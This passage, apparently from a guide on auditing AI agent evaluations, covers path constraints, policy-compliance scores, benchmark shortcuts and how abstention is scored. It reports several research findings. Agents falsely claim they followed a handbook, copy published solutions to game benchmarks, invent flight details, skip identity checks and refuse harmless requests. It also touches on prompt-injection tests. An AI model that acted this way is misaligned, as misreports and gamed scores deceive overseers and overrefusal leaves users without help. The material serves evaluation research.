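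| Must happen at most once | The agent refunds the order at most once | $\neg\mathrm{F}(\text{refund} \wedge \mathrm{X}\,\mathrm{F}\,\text{refund})$ | Holds, since no refund follows step 2 |
| Must hold throughout | The customer's other orders stay intact | $\mathrm{G}\,\text{intact}$ | Holds at all five steps |

An episode satisfies the rule about order if the customer confirms before any refund occurs, or if no refund occurs at all. Episode A satisfies it because the customer confirms at step 3 and there is no refund in steps 1 and 2. Episode B meets neither condition because the agent pays the refund at step 2 and the customer doesn't confirm until step 4. Without the second condition, every episode in which the agent properly declines a refund would fail, because the customer never has an amount to confirm.

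"Never" and "throughout" use the same operator, but "never" applies it to an action and "throughout" applies it to a condition of the database. The rule $\mathrm{G}\,\text{intact}$ catches the earlier case in which an order was cancelled and then reinstated.

More complicated rules combine these forms. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a system for checking agents against temporal rules, gives the example $\mathrm{G}(\text{search} \rightarrow \mathrm{F}\,\text{cite})$, which requires a citation after every search. Its notation can also refer to particular values. The shop needs this because the rule in the table allows an agent to get a "yes" to 30 dollars and then refund 40, the correct amount. The rule should forbid any refund of amount $x$ before the customer confirms amount $x$.

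A constraint may also have to mention the result of a step. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests whether agents follow long workplace handbooks, describes agents that ran a required check and ignored what it returned. One agent accepted an approval as coming from the finance controller, although it had already retrieved every fact it needed to see that the account belonged to a junior analyst. A rule that only requires a lookup before the payment would pass that agent. In nearly every failed episode, the agent also ended by stating confidently that it had followed the handbook, so an evaluator shouldn't accept the agent's report as evidence.

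An agent that does nothing satisfies every rule in the table except the first. Elkoussy and Perez encountered this problem with a rule that every name, file path and number in an answer must appear in something the agent's tools returned. A refusal contains none of these, so it satisfies the rule automatically. For the larger models, most of the apparent improvement under a stricter prompt came from refusals. Path constraints therefore need to be combined with a check on the end state.

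A program can read a refund call from the record, but deciding whether "sure, whatever" confirms a $40 refund takes judgment. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats rules about the meaning of free text as beyond what formulas can check. An auditor can have a person or a judging model label the message that confirms the amount, then have a program check that this message comes before the refund.

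Whoever labels an episode needs to see all of it. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end in the same action, but the action is allowed in one and forbidden in the other because of something earlier, such as a missing approval. A judging model that saw only the last action detected 9% of the violations. When it also had the earlier steps and worked out from them which approvals and data were involved, it detected 96%. The 9% is low partly by design, since the benchmark includes only cases in which no single action reveals the violation. The 96% is more useful because it shows that the history usually contains enough evidence.

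### Reference routes

Benchmarks often come with a reference solution, and reference-route matching checks the path by requiring the agent to make the same calls in the same sequence. This causes false fails because it makes every incidental choice in the reference a requirement. If the shop's reference solution looks up the order before asking for confirmation, an agent that asks first fails, even though the policy doesn't specify when to look up the order.

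The same extra step can be harmless in one task and forbidden in another. In an example from *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents, the agent searches a product catalogue before retrieving the right item. It returns the correct description, but the task permits only a direct retrieval. The workflow's owner decides whether the search is acceptable and, in the paper's approach, writes that decision into the test. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected but entirely correct route.

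Mohammadi's support desk shows that this kind of check can look more reliable in testing than it is in use. A rule requiring a fixed sequence of tools caught all 50 planted cases of a wrong tool and raised no false alarms on correct runs. But a single script had produced those correct runs, so they all followed the required sequence. When a real model operated the desk, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 episodes that had passed the existing checks. Some of the 27 may contain real faults, since the existing checks can't detect a wrong tool. Most probably don't, because a judge told to examine every step flagged only 4 of the 47, although the judge was the same model that had operated the desk.

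Elkoussy and Perez generated their benchmark's constraints from reference runs. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Some ordering failures came from agents that sent several calls at once where the reference run made them one by one. That is a violation only if the prompt asked for the calls in sequence.

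An auditor can avoid the problem by tying each path constraint to a sentence in the task or policy, as with any other obligation, and dropping any constraint without such a sentence. The control cases should include a correct episode that takes a different route and the earlier near-miss in which the refund comes before the confirmation.

### Rules extracted from the agent's instructions

Writing constraints by hand takes time when a policy contains dozens of them. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, automate the work with a system called AgentPex. It converts an episode into a standard form containing the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and full message log. A language model then lists the rules, with a separate request for each category: what the agent may say, the order of its steps, forbidden transitions between tools, and permitted arguments. The prompt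 limits the model to rules stated explicitly in the text. For one airline episode, the model found 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of steps.

A judging model then checks the episode against each category. It turns the rules into a checklist, looks for evidence in the log, counts the violations and gives a score from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score among the categories the system treats as critical.

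AgentPex also predicts a plan of the tool calls that the customer's request should require, and compares the agent's calls with it. This is reference-route matching again, but with a reference that a model generated. The predicted plan counts for more than the stated rules about order, because it is a critical category and the order of steps isn't.

In the paper's main example, a customer with seven flight reservations asks the agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels the right two and gets full marks from τ²-bench, but AgentPex gives it 85. The airline's policy forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and the agent did this four times. It also made subjective comments, which the policy forbids, such as saying the new itinerary "makes more sense". Finally, AgentPex faulted the agent for not retrieving the reservations again to verify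 the cancellations, but that requirement came from the predicted plan.

Sharma and colleagues ran AgentPex on 424 τ²-bench episodes by three models. Of 58 episodes in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. The most common violation in the Claude episodes, with 449 of 723 instances, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The rule against this stops an agent from asking for confirmation and making a payment before the customer answers, but breaking it probably harmed nobody in most cases. GPT-4.1 broke the rule 29 times and o4-mini never did.

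Some of the rarer violations were more serious. In seven cases, o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. If the customer is genuine, the final database is the same either way, so τ²-bench can't detect the violation.

It is harder to say how many of the reported violations are real. Sharma and colleagues compared AgentPex's scores with τ²-bench's, and AgentPex's score for what the agent said separated failures from successes moderately well (an area under the curve of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance). But agreement with an outcome score can't confirm violations that the outcome score can't detect. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that one rule can fall into two categories, so the system may penalise the same action twice.

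A narrower set of rules gives a much lower rate. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) checked successful episodes on τ²-bench's airline tasks against policy clauses written as code. When nothing blocked forbidden calls, 10 of one model's 189 successes (5%) broke a clause, as did 17 of another model's 98 (17%). According to the paper, the 5% rate is low because a forbidden change usually also leaves the final database wrong, so the episode has already failed. On AgentDojo, 71 of 570 successes (12%) contained a violation. Different agents account for part of the gap between 5% and 83%, but the choice of rules probably matters more, so the share of successes with violations is hard to interpret without the list of rules used.

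### Scores that require compliance

Once an evaluator can detect violations, the simplest way to use them is to withhold credit from any success that contains one. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, do this for agents that operate business software through a web browser. Their benchmark attaches 3,057 policy rules to 375 tasks and gives the agent the rules along with every view of the page, so it tests only constraints that the agent has seen. For task $t$, let $C_t$ be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and let $V_t$ be the number of violations. The score, called Completion under Policy, is

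$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \cdot \mathbb{1}[V_t = 0].$$

The checks include several of the forms above. One looks for a sequence of actions, consecutive or not, and another counts how often an action occurs. A third compares the agent's message with a template to verify that the agent asked the user before a critical action. The comparison allows small differences in wording but, like the shop's fixed phrase, could still fail an agent that asks properly in unusual words.

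Levy and colleagues tested three agents built on GPT-4o, now an old model. On average the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without a violation, so about 38% of completions broke a rule. The gap between the two rates is a poor measure of an agent's safety. The weakest agent had the smallest gap, from 12.8% to 10.3%, because it seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to apply. The rate of completion without a violation also depends on the number of rules, falling from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the overall completion rate hardly changed. Scores from benchmarks with different numbers of rules therefore aren't comparable.

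*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applies a stricter test, called procedure-aware evaluation, to τ-bench. GPT-5 reads each transcript with the policy, and a success counts only if it passes six checks. The agent must obey the policy, describe it correctly, report data correctly, take the actions it claims to have taken, respect the customer's wishes and answer their questions. Between 27% and 78% of successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of task. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 68% to 61% on the original test but lost by 16% to 27% on the stricter one.

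Only the first check tests whether the agent's actions on the way to the end state followed the rules, and it accounted for only a minority of the violations on the airline tasks, between 24% and 35% depending on the model. The other checks mostly concern what the agent told the customer. Mistral-Large-3, for example, invented prices and flight details. These are real faults if the task requires accurate information, but the first check alone is a better measure of how often agents break procedure.

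The judge seems fairly reliable when it reports a fault. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had rejected and agreed with about 95% of the rejections. They don't report a similar review of the successes it accepted, so the number of missed violations is unknown. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three agents under test and had the lowest share of rejected successes, which may be partly because it was judging itself. A further check was weaker because it counted a reported forbidden action as confirmed if the action wasn't in the benchmark's list of expected actions, and an unexpected action isn't necessarily forbidden.

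### Where a success came from

Some path constraints concern the source of the agent's information. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in public Python projects, and told them to answer only from files they had read or else to refuse. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered correctly in 59.7% of episodes, but in only 0.3% of episodes was its answer correct and had every name, path and number in it appeared in those files. The model probably remembered popular projects from its training. An evaluator that only compares answers would pass every episode with a correct answer, although nearly all of those episodes broke the instruction.

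Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, use the term "success provenance" for whether a success depended on information that the agent acquired during the episode and that the benchmark hadn't authorised. An agent that opened a page containing the answer might have succeeded without it, so they ran the same questions with only the permitted sources, with an added source containing the right answer, and with a nearly identical added source containing a wrong answer instead. The three models scored 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the right answer than with the wrong one, a difference that merely having an extra document wouldn't explain.

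That difference combines the gain from the right answer with the loss from the wrong one. Compared with no added source, the right answer raised scores by 11.3 to 18.0 points. It also hid a difference in ability between two related models. The larger one led by 5.0 points with only permitted sources, but they scored about the same when the answer was available. The experiment used small, older models and one set of questions. Luo and Peng also planted the answers themselves, so the results don't show how often agents find answers in real benchmarks.

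*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,385 existing episodes from 15 benchmarks for shortcuts. Its method, HackDetect, uses a judging model to look for three things in the records: a shortcut that the benchmark left open, the agent's use of it, and credit for the result. Software then checks that the evidence the judge cites exists. HackDetect doesn't count an agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it. It does count cases in which the agent did nothing clever and the scoring code gave credit for an invalid submission.

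They define score inflation as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it. Calculating $G$ requires a second score for comparison, for example from a rerun after somebody closes the shortcut. Shao and colleagues had one in only five cases, where $G$ ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of these, a task to work out which variables cause which others, the data listed causes before their effects. A method that exploited this order scored 0.639 instead of 0.018. These five cases show that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but they don't give a typical amount of inflation.

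The share of episodes with a confirmed shortcut varied from none in several benchmarks to 67.0% of successful runs in Frontier Science, or about a third of all runs there. In most of the Frontier Science cases, agents found the source paper and copied its solution. For five benchmarks, Shao and colleagues examined only episodes that already looked suspicious, so those rates don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science episodes, HackDetect found 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 others, which suggests its count for that benchmark is somewhat low.

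A shortcut does not always make a pass false. In one task, the agent had to design an efficient sorting procedure, and it submitted a published design that the task description had mentioned. If the instructions forbade published designs, the pass is false. If they didn't, the agent met its obligations and the pass is correct, but the task is not valid because it doesn't test the ability to design anything.

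### When only the result matters

In episode B, the customer received the right amount on the right card and was satisfied, so it is reasonable to ask why any of this should count against the agent.

For many tasks the objection is correct. If the instructions don't mention the path, and the conditions on the end state cover everything that matters, then failing an agent for its route, such as which file a coding agent opened first, is a false fail. Even a stated rule may be intended only as advice. Sharma and colleagues discuss agents that add up prices correctly without using the calculator specified in their policy, and ask whether this is a fault or a sensible way to save effort. They suggest that instructions should distinguish mandatory rules from optional guidance. Where the instructions don't, the auditor has to ask whoever wrote them.

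The objection fails when a rule protects against situations that the test doesn't contain. In ST-WebAgentBench, the simulated user approves every request, so an agent that never asks for permission gets the same results as one that always asks. Real customers sometimes say no. If one in ten of the shop's customers would reject the proposed refund, perhaps because they had decided to keep the lamp, an agent that issues the refund before asking would make an unwanted refund in a tenth of its cases. A test in which every customer agrees would show no errors.

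Checking only the end state also fails when somebody wants to control the path itself, such as who may read a medical record, or when the score is supposed to be evidence of ability. If an agent copied a published solution, its correct result is weak evidence of how it would do on a problem without one. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, expects evaluators to rely more on AI tools that read transcripts, because evaluators increasingly want to know how agents solved tasks as well as whether they did.

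The shop tells the auditor that its rule about confirmation is mandatory, so the auditor checks the 58 remaining passes against the path constraints. Every refund among them went to the original card. The wrong-card refund described earlier was in one of the 6 episodes that had already failed for changing another order. No agent paid twice or made a change that it later reversed, so the auditor doesn't need to decide how strictly to read the rule about other records. But in 4 episodes the agent paid before the customer had confirmed. All four customers accepted the amount afterwards and the final databases are correct, but these are false passes because the rule required confirmation first. The tally is now 54 passes, 43 fails and 3 unknowns. The auditor can also publish the earlier count of 58 for readers who care only about the final database.

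## Abstention, refusal and requests for clarification

The one known fault left in the shop's evaluator is that it fails any refusal that doesn't contain the fixed phrase. The auditor can't just replace the phrase check with a check for an unchanged database, because an agent can leave the database unchanged for many reasons besides refusing.

An agent may leave the database unchanged because it abstained, meaning it deliberately chose not to carry out the request. It can abstain by declining, asking for information, reporting that the task is impossible or stopping. It may also leave the database unchanged because it ran out of steps, crashed or did nothing.

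### Six episodes with the same final database

In each of the six episodes below, a customer wants a refund on the 45-day-old order, which the policy forbids refunding. The database is the same at the end of every episode as at the start.

| What happens | Right verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says it can't refund an order this old | Pass | It declined and told the customer |
| The agent asks when the customer bought the lamp, and the episode ends | Fail | The order record already gives the date |
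| The agent says the refund system is down, although it is working | Fail | The customer gets a false reason and may try again tomorrow |
| The agent keeps looking up orders until it reaches the step limit | Fail | It never answered the request |
| The software running the agent crashes before the agent replies | Unknown | The agent had no chance to finish |
| The agent ends the conversation without a word | Fail | The customer never learns the outcome |

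These verdicts hold only for this request. If the customer has two lamp orders and doesn't say which one to refund, the agent should ask. If the refund tool does return errors, the agent should report them. So for each request, the auditor has to write down whether the agent should abstain and, if so, what it has to tell the customer. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) makes a similar distinction. When a prerequisite is missing or the software doesn't support the operation, the agent must identify the obstacle. When the requirements conflict or leave too much open, it must point out the conflict or ambiguity.

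The evaluator then needs a way to recognise abstention. *Agentic Self-Awareness* gives the agent an explicit "abandon" action, which a program can detect without interpreting text. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses a program to search the tool calls for forbidden changes and a judging model to read the reply. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a judging model reads the agent's reasoning and next action on an impossible task and scores them from 0 to 2. Hesitant or exploratory behaviour gets 1, and carrying on as if the goal were achievable gets 0.

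In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), every task that calls for a refusal comes with a control episode in which the agent finishes without refusing or changing anything. The evaluator must fail this episode. Each of these tasks also has an example of a clean refusal, which the evaluator must recognise.

### When to act and when to abstain

The next table pairs what the agent should have done with what it did, and also includes the silent agent. The last three columns show the verdicts from a check on the final database alone, the shop's original evaluator, and a safety check that looks only for forbidden actions.

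| The agent should | The agent | Right verdict | Database alone | Shop's original evaluator | Forbidden actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Refunds correctly | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refund | Declines | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Refund | Does and says nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Decline | Refunds | Fail | Fail | Fail, unless the reply has the phrase | Fail |
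| Decline | Declines in its own words | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Decline | Does and says nothing | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

As on τ-bench, a check of the database alone would pass an agent that did and said nothing on every request that should be declined. The shop's auditor therefore replaces the phrase check with two others. The database must show no changes, and a person must confirm from the reply that the agent told the customer it would not give the refund. The auditor applies these checks to the fails and finds 5 episodes in which the agent properly declined and failed only because its reply lacked the phrase. The tally becomes 59 passes, 38 fails and 3 unknowns.

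Two more control cases test the balance between acting and abstaining. One agent declines every request, and the other grants every request. If declining is the right response in a share $q$ of the tasks, a correct evaluator gives the first agent a score of $q$ and the second at most $1-q$. A higher score for either agent means the evaluator has given false passes. Both agents are needed because the check for forbidden actions correctly fails the second agent on every request that calls for a refusal, and its error shows only when it gives the first agent a perfect score.

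The controls can also expose a bad formula for combining verdicts. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four agent-safety benchmarks, including R-Judge, in which a model labels stored agent records as safe or unsafe. R-Judge's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share $\pi$ of records that are unsafe, so

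$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

With $\pi = 0.527$, this comes to 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The constant answer scores only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records.

### A scorer that skips the decision to ask

The tool-use benchmark BFCL contains tasks that call for a question, but its scoring code doesn't check whether the agent asks one. Liu and Han (2026) examined its 800 multi-turn tasks in *Asking Earns Nothing*. In half of them, one turn is missing either a value from the user's request or a function from the agent's tools. According to the official task definition, the agent should then ask for what is missing or reply in words, without calling a tool. The reference solution for that turn is therefore empty, and the scoring code skips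 any turn with an empty reference.

In one task, the user wants to buy shares but doesn't name the company. An agent gets no credit for asking which company, and it loses nothing on that turn if it guesses and places an order, although a wrong order may cause a failure later. The user's messages are scripted, so the next one names the company whatever the agent has said. If the agent then asks again, perhaps to confirm the company, it gets no answer, and the whole task fails because the turn has no tool call where the reference has one. BFCL's maintainers once had a check on the turn where information is missing, but they removed it after eight days and chose to test only whether the agent performs correctly once it has the information.

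Liu and Han found a way to score the decision from saved records. Each task with something missing has a twin that is identical except that nothing is missing. They kept 223 pairs in which the complete request calls for an action that changes the environment, such as placing an order, and computed

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{acts} \mid \text{complete}] + \Pr[\text{holds back} \mid \text{missing}]\big).$$

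An agent "acts" if it attempts any call that would change the environment, so looking something up doesn't count. Agents that always act and agents that never act both score 50%. The table shows four of the seven models tested, with the official score for the same 223 incomplete tasks.

| Model | Official score | Acts when complete | Holds back when missing | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
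| gpt-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

Qwen3.6-27B ranks first by official score and gpt-5.4 ranks sixth, but gpt-5.4 has the highest decision accuracy, though its lead is small enough to be partly chance. The figures still show that gpt-5.4's 26-point deficit doesn't come from worse judgement about when to ask.

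An agent could hold back by saying nothing, so Liu and Han had a judging model read the replies. In 86.5% of them, the agent asked for the missing information or reported that the function was unavailable. They also checked each incomplete request by hand and removed eight that didn't call for a question, including one with a missing user ID for an account that was already logged in. Some other cases are debatable. If the function for moving a file is missing, an agent can copy the file and delete the original. The official definition still requires it to stop and ask, but a user might well prefer the workaround. Giving credit for such workarounds, and for steps that didn't depend on the missing item, raised every model's score, and gpt-5.4 still ranked first.

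Finally, Liu and Han instructed gpt-5.4 to act directly and not ask questions. On tasks with a missing value, it then acted anyway 22.8% of the time, up from 11.4%. Its decision accuracy hardly changed, because it also acted more often when the request was complete. Yet its official score rose by 13.5 and 16.0 points on the two groups of incomplete tasks. Much of this gain was legitimate. In about 55% of the tasks that went from fail to pass, the agent had previously asked for the information, received it and then stopped working on a later turn, and the new instruction prevented this. But a developer who tuned an agent to this score would see the improvement and miss the extra guessing. The opposite instruction, given to gemma-4-31B-it, improved its decision accuracy by 4.5 points without a significant gain in any official score.

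An evaluation can give questions a purpose by answering them. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a judging model decides whether each reply is a question or a final answer. If it is a question, the judge plays the user and reveals more information. The evaluator must still look for questions that the agent failed to ask. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) measures the quality of questions only at the points where the agent asked one, so an agent that asks a single good question and guesses everywhere else gets full marks on that measure. (A question that nobody answers may also leave the outcome of the episode unknown.)

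### Stopping after a failed check

In BFCL, the agent can see from the request that something is missing, whereas in DMAIC-Bench, the benchmark of industrial data analysis described earlier, it has to calculate whether it should stop. For example, it must check the measuring instrument before it analyses a manufacturing process. If the instrument contributes more than 30% of the variation in the study, or can't distinguish at least five categories, any later analysis is worthless.

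Peng and colleagues built pairs of tasks in which the agent faces the same decision with different data, so that a check passes in one task and fails in the other. The agent should continue if the check passes, and stop or take another route if it fails. Stopping earns credit only for valid work done up to that point, so an agent can't score by stopping immediately. On average, 13 models chose correctly 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% when it failed. In 174 of the 548 errors after a failed check, the agent had correctly calculated and recorded the failing result before running the forbidden analysis.

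The 19% depends on a strict criterion that counts any forbidden computation as an error, even if the agent discards the result. Experts reviewed a sample to see whether the final reports relied on invalid evidence. Under the strict criterion, accuracy on this sample was 90% when the check passed and 17% when it failed. Under the experts' judgments, it was 75% and 50%, which narrows the gap from 73 points to 25. The strict criterion is right if the task forbids running the analysis, but if the task forbids only relying on the result, many of those errors are false fails.

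Agents may also continue because nobody told them that stopping was acceptable. Peng and colleagues repeated the tasks after telling the agents that stopping when justified counts as completing the task. GPT-6-astra's accuracy after failed checks rose from 23% to 79%, but 12 of the 13 models stayed below 50%. Unclear instructions therefore explain much of GPT-6-astra's failure to stop, but little of most other models' failure. An auditor who finds that agents rarely abstain should check whether the instructions allowed it before blaming the agents' judgement.

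### Tasks that nobody can complete

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of computer use, includes tasks that are impossible by design and gives the agent a FAIL action for declaring a task infeasible. On an impossible task, the agent scores 1 if it uses this action and 0 otherwise. An agent that clicks around until it reaches the step limit scores 0, even if it leaves the computer in the same state as one that used FAIL.

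Of the 369 tasks, 30 (8.1%) are infeasible, mostly because a user asked for a feature that the software had dropped or never had. An agent that immediately chose FAIL on every task would therefore score 8.1% without using the computer. That is a higher score than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input achieved when Xie and colleagues tested them in 2024. Today's agents score far higher, so the infeasible tasks matter less to the total, but a score below about 8% on this benchmark never showed that an agent could operate a computer.

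The FAIL action avoids the problem of matching phrases, but the evaluator still relies on the label "infeasible" being right. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) acknowledges that agents found ways to do some of the tasks labelled infeasible. One was to customise the background of the code editor VS Code, which its built-in options don't allow but an extension does. When the label is wrong, the evaluator fails an agent that completes the task and passes one that gives up. In other tasks the right response is unclear. If a user wants Bluetooth switched off and it is already unavailable, the agent could reasonably report success or declare the task infeasible. OSWorld's maintainers fixed some instructions by adding restrictions, such as using only a program's built-in features.

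Feasible tasks can also become impossible when websites change. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed OSWorld and found that about 10% of the benchmark's tasks rely on live data from the internet. An agent that correctly reports that a task has become impossible is wrongly marked as failing until somebody updates the label. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) removed any task that remained infeasible or ambiguous after revision. This makes the labels easier to defend, but a benchmark with only feasible tasks can't show whether an agent knows when to stop.

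The agent's instructions affect the result too. The OSWorld prompt in OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) gives the agent full authority to act and instructs it not to ask for confirmation. It also includes the words the agent should use to declare a task infeasible. Requiring a fixed phrase is fair if the agent has been told the phrase, but the shop's agent had not been. A score obtained under such a prompt is poor evidence of how often the agent would ask for confirmation without it.

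### When inability counts as safety

In safety benchmarks, the right response to a harmful request is to refuse, and an agent that tries to comply but fails can look as if it refused. AgentHarm gives agents harmful multi-step tasks and measures the fraction of each task's grading criteria that the agent meets. In their audit, Wang, Han and colleagues defined the safety score as 1 minus the average of this fraction. An agent that agrees to commit fraud but can't work the tools therefore gets the same perfect score as one that refuses. AgentHarm records refusals separately, but this score doesn't include them.

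Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest AgentHarm safety score, at 0.89. It also failed to produce valid output in 184 of 300 tests on another benchmark, so inability may explain part of its safety score. But weak models don't always get high safety scores. Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse than Llama-3.1-8B on a test of scientific knowledge, and its safety score was only 0.35. To tell whether an agent is unwilling or unable to do a harmful task, an auditor needs its refusal rate and its success rate on harmless tasks that use the same tools.

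InjecAgent, the benchmark with the invalid outputs, tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the results of its tools. Its usual score covers only valid outputs. Wang, Han and colleagues also calculated the score with every invalid output counted as a successful attack, and again with every one counted as a safe response.

| Model | Valid outputs | Safe, among valid outputs | If invalid means attacked | If invalid means safe |
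|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 of 300 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 297 of 300 | 71.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash is far ahead under the first two rules and slightly behind under the third. Counting garbled output as safe can be defensible if the only concern is whether the attack worked, since an agent that can't call a tool can't obey the attacker, but it gives no evidence that the agent would resist an attack. Wang, Han and colleagues left the scores missing for two models that had no usable AgentHarm result, instead of treating the models as safe.

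An agent can also look safe by refusing too much. In a separate test of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, Claude-3-Haiku refused 60%, and it had the second-highest AgentHarm score. Across the 17 models with both results, refusal rates on that test were not associated with AgentHarm scores, so excessive refusal doesn't generally explain the AgentHarm ranking. AgentDojo, the fourth benchmark in the audit, reports security and usefulness separately, so an agent that refuses everything would score low on usefulness.

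### A scoring rule for "I don't know"

In question answering, a score rewards abstention only when abstaining has a higher expected score than guessing. Under ordinary grading, a correct answer gets 1 point and everything else gets 0. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this incentive helps explain why models state falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for abstaining.

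They propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and stating it in the question. A correct answer gets 1 point, abstaining gets 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when the model's confidence $p$ is above the threshold $t$. With $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which doesn't follow from its formula.) At 80% confidence, the expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so the model should abstain.

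The choice of threshold can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a cautious model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 54 right and abstains on the other 40. A bolder model gives the same 60 answers and guesses on the remaining 40, getting 10 of them right. Ordinary grading puts the bolder model ahead by 64 to 54. With $t = 0.75$, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the cautious model scores $54 - 6 \times 3 = 36$ and the bolder one $64 - 36 \times 3 = -44$. They tie at $t = 0.25$, because a quarter of the extra guesses are right.

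Stating the threshold makes the test fair, since a model can't be expected to know how cautious to be without it. It also lets an auditor ask the same questions at several thresholds and see whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

### What abstention is worth

The same algebra applies to actions, but the threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If a correct refund earns a shop 10 dollars in goodwill and a wrong one costs it 40, the agent should refund only when it is more than 80% sure that the customer is entitled to the money, since $40/(40+10) = 0.8$. If the goodwill is worth 160 dollars, the threshold drops to 20%. No evaluator can find the right value for goodwill in the records. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, which differ between applications and users. They accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as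 the question states it.

A score that combines feasible and infeasible tasks also depends on the proportion of each in the benchmark. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) uses a single score that gives credit for completing a feasible task or stopping on an infeasible one. The best model averaged 61.2%. An agent that tends to stop would score higher on a benchmark with more infeasible tasks, without having improved.

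GPT-6-astra's results on DMAIC-Bench show that the choice of summary can change the conclusion. The permission that made it stop more often after failed checks also lowered its accuracy after passed checks, from 82% to 67%. The simple average of the two rates rose from about 53% to 73%, but only 52 of the 300 decisions followed a failed check, so the share of all decisions that were right fell from about 72% to 69%. Whether the permission helped depends on how often checks fail in the factory and on whether an invalid analysis does more harm than a needless stop. An evaluator's report should therefore give both rates, as *AgentAbstain* does for its 263 pairs of tasks, so that readers can weigh the two errors for themselves. An agent that is better on both rates is the better choice regardless of how the errors are weighted.

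## Outcomes the record cannot settle

After the check on refusals, the shop's tally stands at 59 passes, 38 fails and 3 unknowns. The auditor then compares the time stamps on the saved files and finds that five of the passing episodes have no saved final state. In each, the file labelled "final database" dates from just after the refund, although the conversation continued for several more minutes. The log of tool calls stops at the same moment. The refund is correct, but nobody can tell whether the agent later changed something else in the shop's records, so the earlier checks covered only part of these episodes. The auditor changes all five to "unknown", which makes the tally 54 passes, 38 fails and 8 unknowns.

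### Fails, missing evidence and broken runs

An episode can lack a pass for several reasons, and each needs a different response.

| What happened | What it is | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid the wrong card | Fail | Counts it against the agent |
| The software never saved the final database | Unknown | Looks for other evidence and, if there is none, leaves the outcome open |
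| The scoring code crashed on a complete record | Evaluator error | Repairs the code and scores the record again |
| The shop's server went down while the agent was working | Interrupted run | Reports it separately and, if possible, runs the task again |
| The saved database belongs to another customer's request | Invalid record | Rejects the file and any verdict that relied on it |

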